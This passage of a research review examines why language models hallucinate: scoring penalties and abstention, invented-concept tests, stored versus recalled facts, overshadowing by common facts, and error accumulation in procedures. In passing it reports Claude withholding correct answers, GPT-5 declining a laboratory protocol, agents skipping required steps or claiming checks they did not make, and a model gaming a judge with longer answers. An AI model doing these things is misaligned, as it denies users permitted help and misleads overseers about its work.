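| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
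| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong menu name may waste a minute, while a wrong option in a command that deletes files could destroy someone's work. A similar comparison can decide when to retrieve a document. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will still guess when the penalty is 9.

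### How models respond to penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the choice between a model that guesses and one that abstains. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then added a consistency check in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

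| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude, but it lowered the accuracy of all four. A developer comparing models on accuracy alone would therefore reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, every model scored better with the check.

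The models also changed their behaviour when the prompt stated the scoring rule. With the penalty set at 1, stating it in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the prompt said that abstaining earned nothing and told the model to make its best guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding some correct answers.

But the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Incentives in the prompt can't fully correct overconfidence. The experiment doesn't show that past grading caused the guessing. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

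Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis found these hallucination rates in October and November 2026 on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions discourage guessing. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
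| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Both Gemini figures also appear in the Artificial Analysis results for version 1.1 of the test.

That version's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. These scores and the models' hallucination rates imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone, but the penalty for wrong answers puts Carbon ahead.

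Google's models have changed quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of the test. The questions have changed since then, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Frequent guessing is evidently not a fixed property of large language models. The figures fit the incentive argument, but confirming it would require details of how Google trained the models.

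However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, and one that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Testing abstention on rare facts is difficult because someone has to find the right answers first. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this by inventing 62,411 concepts. Some are technical terms made from parts of real ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". Others are names of events, places and creative works, such as "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any concept that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

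They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, when it originated and where. Any reply that treated the concept as real without enough caveats counted as a hallucination. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies, and its judgments agreed well with those of four people on a sample of 120. These are some of the hallucination rates on a subset of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
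|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

When asked whether an invented term existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always recognised that it didn't, but when asked what the term meant, it made up a meaning about a third of the time. Asking what a term means implies that it exists. Asking for instructions likewise implies that the task is possible, as when a guitarist asks how to import tablature into a program that can't read it. Questions about a term's uses or advantages also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

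Larger models were not always better. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the most cautious models also abstained more often on common, real concepts, so part of their success came from a general tendency to abstain. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them.

Researchers tested whether invented concepts are a good substitute for rare ones, defined as real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.32 between invented concepts and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times.

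This is a fairly close match, but it doesn't mean the rates were equal. A model could abstain on 90% of invented concepts and 50% of rare ones and still fit the pattern. Rare concepts also have right answers, so a model that doesn't abstain on one may be correct. The 64 combinations came from only eight models, none of them a leading model in late 2026. Human raters also found the invented names less specific than real ones.

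An invented concept is entirely unfamiliar to a model, but a user may name a famous program and ask about one obscure detail. The familiar name may make the model less likely to abstain, possibly through internal features that suppress refusal. PhantomBench is therefore a better guide to questions about an unknown product than to questions about an obscure setting in a well-known one.

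## Missing facts, unrecalled facts and facts displaced by commoner ones

When a model gives a wrong answer about something rare, it may never have stored the right one, it may have stored it but fail to recall it for that question, or it may give an answer that belongs to something more common. For example, someone might ask which option makes a little-known backup program skip a folder. If the training data didn't mention the option, the model can only guess. If the data included the manual, the model might be able to complete the manual's sentence about the option and still get the question wrong. Or it might name the option that a much more popular backup program uses.

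The remedy depends on the cause. A missing fact has to be supplied through more training data or a document, while the model may recall a stored fact if it is asked differently or reasons for longer. The wrong answer alone often doesn't reveal the cause, because a model might name the popular program's option whether or not it has stored the right one.

### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

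Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from unrecalled ones. They count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given text resembling its training data. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

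To test encoding, they gave a model the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and had the model continue it. In another version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name. To test recall, they removed the Wikipedia text and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two, which they call reverse questions, gave his name and asked for the band. Each pair had one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.

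Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade was *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones, leaving out abstentions and partly correct answers. A fact counted as encoded if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known if it was above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers tested recall with and without thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They turned thinking off for the encoding tests, because a model might otherwise work an answer out instead of reproducing it.

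These are the results for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% | 57% |

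The strongest models had encoded nearly all of these facts, but more than a quarter of the facts were not recalled without thinking. Within the Gemma family, increasing size mainly helped models encode more facts. The share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest, while the share encoded but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

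Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but to know the fact it must answer four questions correctly, two ordinary and two reverse. A model that can name Love and Money's bassist, but not the band he helped to form, therefore counts as failing to recall the fact. Such failures were common. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it answered both ordinary questions correctly for 83% and both reverse questions for 74%. When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than ordinary ones, so the models seem to have stored the link between the two names without being able to produce it in both directions.

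The encoding test can also overcount the facts a model has stored, because about a hundred words of an article may be enough for the model to predict a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro select only facts that were not easy to predict from the preceding text.

### Rare facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. By these figures, it failed to recall about 40 of every 100 rare facts, although it had encoded about 35 of those 40.

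The strict definition of knowledge can't have created this difference by itself, because it was the same for both groups. In ten of the 13 models, the gap between rare and popular facts was much larger for recall than for encoding. The exceptions were the three smaller Gemma models, which had failed to store many of the rare facts.

A different method also suggests that many wrong answers are failures of recall. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Giving the models a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

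The first token of the correct answer also gives the model information, so the model might complete an answer it had never connected with the question. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that correcting an error this way doesn't prove the model had encoded the fact. But the models could also answer most of the questions they corrected by reasoning, without the hint. The hint corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when it had ranked below the thousandth.

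This matters for rare facts because their right answers tend to rank lower. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence. On TriviaQA, which is mostly about well-known subjects, the right first token was among the top five for more than half the questions. On the more obscure PopQA, over 34% of the right answers were missing from the top 100. The paper treats these as gaps in knowledge. Many may be, but a fact the model has stored could also rank low if the question fails to bring it out.

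### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for the rare group and 11 for the popular group. Prompting Gemma models to reason step by step was less useful. It led them to answer more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently.

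Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when there is nothing to work out, such as who played bass in a band. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. One is that writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it has to answer. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the gain did not come merely from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the SimpleQA results worse.

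The content of the reasoning also helps. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers extracted the list, removed the statement that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of related facts helped more than filler of the same length.

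The related facts come from the same unreliable memory, and errors in them can carry over into the final answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41% of attempts where the related facts were all true, but in only 26% where at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors at every stage, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The difference was then smaller but in the same direction.

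Ma and Hewitt found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

### Errors on facts the model got right elsewhere

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied recall failures in an older model, Llama 2 7B. They asked for each fact in several ways and kept the facts for which some answers were right and others wrong. For example, the model could complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field?", it replied that the field was not clear from the information provided.

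They sorted about 200 errors by type and by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page over the past year:

| Page views | Wrong answer | Uncertain reply | Irrelevant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |

The researchers found no significant link between a subject's popularity and the type of error this model made when it failed to recall a fact it could produce elsewhere. In every popularity group, slightly over half of the errors were wrong answers rather than uncertain ones.

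The table doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to recall as popular ones, because it counts only errors and so can't give an error rate for any group. The paper's main text reports a weak link between low popularity and failed recall, but its appendix reports no significant relation. The method also leaves out every fact the model never got right, which probably removes many of the rarest. A single right answer may also be a lucky guess when the question is about something like a person's continent or sport.

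Jiang and colleagues also examined the 32 successive layers of Llama 2 7B with the logit lens, a technique that shows which token would rank first if the model stopped after a given layer. At the layer where the right answer did best, it ranked first in 78% of successful cases but only 31% of failures. In most failures, then, the right answer never ranked first. In some, it gained a high probability midway and later layers suppressed it.

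### How a common fact displaces a rarer one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied how language models handle competing facts. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian but would be a good answer without the word "African". They use the term overshadowing for errors like this, where a model gives the answer that fits the common part of a question despite the few words that should have changed it.

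They measured it with pairs of statements that share most of their wording. The relative hallucination rate, R, is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. If a model is right on 90% of the common questions but also gives the common answer to 45% of the rarer ones, R is 0.5. They found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

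R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

- P is relative popularity, the number of training examples of the common statement divided by the number of the rarer one.
- L is relative length, the number of tokens in the whole question divided by the number that distinguish it from the common question. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the question from one about a famous politician, so L is 7.
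- S is the size of the model.
- α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ are constants fitted to the results.

Each equation holds the other two quantities fixed. Raising P from 10 to 100 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 1 to 10. The increase can't continue forever, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time. The experiments only tested ratios up to 100 to 1.

To control these quantities, Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. They then fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ordinary sentences about invented facts, and used the fitted curves to predict how often these models would hallucinate. The predictions were off by 8% on average, or about 4 percentage points if the true rate was 50%. For leading commercial models they had only individual examples, since they could not control the training data.

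Because P is a ratio, a fact can be overshadowed without being rare. A fact that appears 1,000 times against a competitor's 100,000 has the same P as one that appears 10 times against a competitor's 1,000. The result for model size is more surprising, because larger models generally get more rare facts right. Both findings can be true if a larger model stores more facts but also follows common patterns more strongly. It is unknown which effect is greater in today's largest models.

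Some evidence suggests that the displaced fact is still in the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the full question with its predictions when they hid the neglected words, then favoured answers that were more likely when those words were visible. Without further training, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on their synthetic test from 21% to 47%.

A newer fact can also displace an older one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements of each. The model could no longer give some earlier facts in answer to any test question, even though statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. In 69% of its answers about these facts, the model gave the newest fact instead. Training on varied examples left only three facts in this state.

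Fame alone does not predict which answer a model gives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and scored each scientist's fame by the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page. Hallucination rates were lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Overshadowing depends on how often an answer appears with the wording of the question, which is different from its general fame. For example, *DECK* (2026) found that when asked for an obscure person's occupation, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes settled on the most common answer to questions of that form.

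### Which cause applies to product instructions

It would be risky to conclude from the Wikipedia results that a leading model has stored most product instructions and merely fails to recall them. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, from a source that developers are likely to favour for training data, and they warn that the findings may not hold for other kinds of text. Even their least viewed pages belong to an encyclopedia that many other websites copy, whereas a setting in a minor program may appear on a single help page.

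For obscure products, missing facts may therefore still be the main cause of errors. This is an inference, as none of these studies tested product manuals, but it fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy is low when few documents contain a fact. In the small Gemma models, where storage is the limit, encoding failures also outnumber recall failures. The same may be true of a large model for facts that appeared far less often in its training data than anything in Wikipedia. In a case like Soundslice's, the correct answer had hardly ever been written down, so there was probably nothing to recall.

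Recall failures are more plausible for well-documented products, and the structure of manuals may add to them. A reference page usually names an option and then explains what it does. Users tend to know what they want to do and need the option's name, so their questions reverse the manual's order.

Product questions also seem prone to overshadowing. "How do I turn on track changes in" could end with Microsoft Word or a little-known word processor. The two questions differ only in the product's name, so L is high. Far more pages explain Word, so P may be well above the 100 to 1 that Zhang and colleagues tested. A model that gave Word's menu path for the other program would make the same kind of mistake Qwen made with Bengio.

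WikiProfile's method could test these possibilities. A researcher could give a model a manual page up to the name of a menu and see whether it supplies the name. The researcher could then ask for the menu in an ordinary question and compare any wrong answer with the path in a more popular program. The menu names would have to be hard to guess, because a model that completes "open the File" with "menu" has not shown that it stored anything about the product.

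## How instructions differ from single facts

Product instructions usually contain several facts. To explain how to turn on track changes in a word processor, a model needs the names of a menu and an entry in it. It also needs steps it can work out without knowing the program, such as opening the document first.

A procedure can go wrong in more places than a single fact, although a model may not need to have seen all of it in training. Rarity should matter less than it does for quiz questions if most of the procedure is general knowledge, but errors on rare facts should add up if much of it is specific to one product.

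### The parts of a procedure

One example of a procedure, from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), is a recipe for glazed nuts in a Crock Pot, an electric slow cooker. It has five parts:

- The goal is spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze.
- The actions include pouring melted butter over the nuts and stirring in powdered sugar.
- The order matters in places. The spices go on only after the glaze has formed.
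- The conditions determine when an action starts or stops. The cook leaves the lid off until the glaze is crisp.
- The parameters are values, such as 15 minutes on high and then two to three hours on low.

A model can get one part of a procedure wrong and the rest right. One model's version of this recipe listed plausible actions but left out the cooking times and the lid. Omissions like these can make a procedure false even if every sentence in it is true, because a list of steps implies that following them will achieve the goal.

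### Other meanings of "procedural hallucination"

Researchers also use the phrase "procedural hallucination" for problems other than false instructions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's failure to report a value that is already in its prompt. In one test, the prompt set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, then asked for KEY1. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers repeated the correct value at intervals before the question, the model got 399 right. Retrieval alone would not fix this, because the information was already in the prompt.

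Others use the phrase for an agent that departs from a prescribed workflow. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) simulated assistants that followed the wrong workflow, skipped or repeated steps, pursued a different goal, or kept interrupting the task with an extra demand. For example, an assistant arranging a flat viewing might say nothing false but keep asking the customer to confirm his name, so the booking makes no progress. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied agents for industrial maintenance and found that 38.5% of the failures it identified involved skipping, reordering or fabricating required steps. An agent can skip a safety check without stating anything false, unless it reports that it made the check.

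"Procedural" has yet another meaning in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), where it describes abstract training data that simple algorithms generate.

### Inferable steps and arbitrary details

An inferable step is one that general knowledge of the task can supply. An arbitrary detail, such as a menu name, is one that somebody chose and that general knowledge can't supply. One way to tell them apart is to ask what someone who knows the task well but has never seen the product would write.

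Some cases are hard to classify. Two of the cases below come from Chang and colleagues, and two come from *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of procedures from the how-to website wikiHow.

| Task | Inferable | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze nuts in a slow cooker | Melt the butter, let the nuts cool | Very little |
| Sell a share of a jointly owned flat | Notify the co-owners, give them time to reply | The 30-day wait |
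| Check how long a Linux computer has been running | Open a terminal, type a command | The command `uptime` and its option `-p` |
| Blur the background in Zoom's mobile app | Open the app, join a meeting, look for a settings menu | The names and places of the menu entries |

A number in a procedure is not always arbitrary. The cooking times in the recipe depend on how sugar and heat behave, so an experienced cook could estimate them, and a range of values would work. The cook could also work out that the lid has to come off, because trapped steam would keep the glaze soft.

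Someone who knows that co-owners have the right to buy first can infer that the seller must give them time, but not that the law allows 30 days, because that number is arbitrary. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the wait, and the automated judge marked its answer as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both passed. They mentioned a statutory period but not its length, which the seller would still have to look up.

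The `-p` in `uptime -p` is short for "pretty" and makes the output easier to read. General knowledge of Linux would not be enough to predict this option, because the same letter means different things in different commands. In `mkdir -p`, for example, it creates any missing parent folders. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B left the option out, but this did no harm because `uptime` alone also shows how long the computer has been running.

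Mobile apps often put extra settings behind three dots, so a model could guess that step in the Zoom path without having read anything about Zoom. The next menu entry is harder to guess, and the reference answer accepts either "Virtual Background" or "Background and Filters". Llama 3.1 8B named the right entry, but then told the user to choose a replacement background and never mentioned Blur. It got the arbitrary details of a very popular app right but missed a step that the question had practically named, so not every error in product instructions comes from a missing product fact.

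The division is therefore a matter of degree. The less often a knowledgeable person would guess a detail correctly, the more arbitrary it is. Conventions make some of a maker's choices easy to guess. The hardest details should be those of an obscure product that breaks the usual conventions, because a model has seen little about the product and its best guess will be wrong.

### How errors accumulate

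Suppose a set of instructions contains ten details and a model gets each one right with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error on one detail doesn't change the chance of an error on another, the probability that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With *n* details, each right with probability *p*, it is *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per detail | All 5 right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
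|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A model that answers 95% of single questions about a product correctly could make at least one mistake in 40% of its ten-detail instructions, even if it is no worse at procedures than at single facts. A test has to account for the number of details to show that procedures are harder for any other reason.

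Errors are often not independent, since all ten details in a procedure may come from the same help page. If a model has learned everything about 95% of products and nothing about the other 5%, it gets 95% of the details right and also 95% of the whole procedures. At the other extreme, if no procedure contains more than one error, a 5% error rate across ten details means that 50% of the procedures contain an error. An average accuracy of 95% per detail is therefore compatible with anything from 50% to 95% of the procedures being fully correct.

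One mistake can also lead to another. A model that invents a menu will probably have to invent the entries in it. The probability of a fully correct procedure is always

P(all right) = P(1st right) × P(2nd right, if the 1st is) × P(3rd right, if the first two are) × …

If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of ten details right, given that it got the earlier ones right, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, whether or not the errors are independent. A test that asks about each detail separately doesn't measure these conditional probabilities, because the model's earlier answers aren't in its context.

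The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, but a procedure can still work despite some errors, as the missing `-p` shows. It can also fail because its steps are in the wrong order, even if every detail is right.

### When a general method makes up for rarity

Inferable steps should depend less on how often a model has seen a particular procedure, because the model can apply a method it learned elsewhere. Some early evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and counted how often each number appeared in its training data. After two worked examples, the model got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth, though even the rare numbers had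 appeared millions of times.

Converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, was an exception. After eight examples, GPT-J was almost always right, and the frequency of the number made little difference. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model had probably learned a rule that worked for any number, although they may have failed to identify the frequency that mattered.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had not been in the training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning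 questions about arithmetic, slopes or linear equations.

A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to have a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Many of the most influential documents showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample.

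The comparison was somewhat uneven because Ruis and colleagues chose types of reasoning question on which the models were at least 80% accurate, but a set of factual questions that the models got half wrong. They also use "procedural knowledge" to mean general methods, such as dividing the change in *y* by the change in *x*, which contain no arbitrary details. If the result extends to instructions, a model can learn an inferable step from many documents about similar tasks, but can learn a menu name only from documents that contain it.

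### A test of everyday procedures

Chang and colleagues tested procedures on a much larger scale. They used GPT-4.1 to extract 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages. The procedures covered 14 topics, including cooking, law and transport. They set aside 7,000 procedures for testing. Each model received a goal, a list of the items needed and the number of steps, and wrote one sentence per step.

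A model then judged whether the result contained a critical failure, meaning a departure from the original procedure serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. Such failures included omissions, unnecessary actions, contradictions and severe vagueness. A different route to the same goal was acceptable.

Annotators found this hard to judge in early trials. Some marked every difference as a failure, while others missed obvious failures in fluent text. After more training, three annotators labelled 200 procedures, and each agreed with the other two on 85% to 88% of them. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83%. To save money, the researchers trained a small open model to imitate GPT-5's judgments, and it agreed with the majority on 80.5%.

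This is good enough for comparing models but not for deciding whether a particular procedure works. Some verdicts also look inconsistent. For a laboratory protocol, neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro gave temperatures or times for the cycling program. Claude passed with "appropriate cycling conditions", while Gemini failed for omitting those details from its "optimized" program. GPT-5 declined to provide the protocol, which also counted as a failure, so the failure rate doesn't measure hallucination alone.

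GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models in the main comparison, with 68% of its procedures free of critical failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. All three are now old models.

The number of steps was the main predictor of difficulty. After adjusting for topic, the number of items and the length of the answer, each additional step reduced the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by about 20%. For GPT-5, the reduction was 15%.

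Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of five-step procedures, which is odds of 1.5. Based on the measured effect, five more steps would reduce the odds to about 0.5, or a success rate of 33%. If errors were independent and each step equally difficult, the rate would fall to 0.6², or 36%. The measured effect is therefore about as large as the accumulation of errors alone would produce. Longer procedures may also contain harder steps, so this doesn't prove that accumulation is the cause.

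### Repeated exposure to the same page

Chang and colleagues also tested whether seeing a procedure more often helps a model write it. They took two OLMo 3 models at the end of their main pretraining and trained them on another 10 billion tokens. Some web pages appeared in this extra text once, three, six or ten times, and others never appeared. They then tested the models on 13,500 procedures from these pages, with equal numbers from each group.

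They also measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, while a perplexity of 1 means it predicts every token with certainty.

| Times the page appeared | Perplexity, 7 billion parameters | Score | Perplexity, 32 billion parameters | Score |
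|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 39.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 1.4 | 38.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 37.9 |

By the tenth exposure, both models could predict the pages almost word for word, but they were hardly better at writing the procedures. The smaller model scored 14.0 without any exposure, peaked at 17.3 after one and scored 16.5 after ten. With about 2,700 procedures in each group, the differences between one exposure and ten could easily be due to chance. The gain from the first exposure is probably real, especially for the larger model.

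Going from one copy of a procedure to ten slightly lowered both scores, which counts against the idea that models fail on everyday procedures mainly because they have seen them too few times. On the quiz questions that Kandpal and colleagues studied, by contrast, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher when there were ten times as many relevant documents. Model size made far more difference than the number of copies. The larger model did about twice as well on pages left out of the extra text as the smaller one did on pages it had nearly memorised.

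However, the experiment doesn't show that exposure is irrelevant. The models may have seen these or similar pages earlier in pretraining, so a count of zero doesn't mean a procedure was new to them. A model may also learn less from ten identical copies than from ten different explanations. Even when a model has stored a page, it may fail to recall the contents, as Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia facts.

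Another result suggests that general skill matters. Reinforcement learning on 100,000 other procedures raised Qwen3 8B's score from 38.5 to 48.6. Training only on science and technology procedures raised the score almost as much, to 47.9, and raised the score on cooking procedures by 7.5 points. The model is very unlikely to have learned cooking facts from science pages, so it may have learned to include conditions and parameters, or to write in a way the judge preferred. In an earlier run without a reward for keeping to the right length, its answers became about 50% longer than the originals and its score reached 67.

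This evidence doesn't cover product instructions, because Chang and colleagues filtered out most of them. They excluded procedures that depended on a particular company, website, program or brand, and those that required a user interface, because such instructions go out of date and are hard to check without the product. The filter also removed calculations, creative tasks and lists with no real order. In a sample of how-to pages, 70% yielded a usable procedure before this filtering and 24% did after it, though the paper doesn't break the losses down by reason. The benchmark therefore mostly tests steps that can be inferred, and its exposure result can't be extended to menu names or command options.

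### Putting steps in order

StepBench includes product instructions. Rahmani and colleagues took 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, in 81 categories, and based several tasks on each. Models had to choose a missing step from four options, find a step that didn't belong, put shuffled steps in order, and write the next step. Separately, the models wrote a full plan from the goal alone.

Ordering was the hardest of these tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, recovered the exact order of 63.0% of the procedures. Its accuracy was 86.8% on procedures with two steps, where random guessing would get half right, and 33.1% on those with nine or more. But it wrote full plans without a critical failure 92.1% of the time.

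Part of this gap comes from the scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference order, although someone baking a cake can often measure the flour before or after the sugar. With nine or more steps, GPT-5.6-sol's answers were usually still close to the reference. The references also contain mistakes. GPT-4.1 prepared them by removing and reordering steps, and human reviewers judged only 81.5% of a sample to be correct. The 63.0% therefore understates how often the model gives a workable order.

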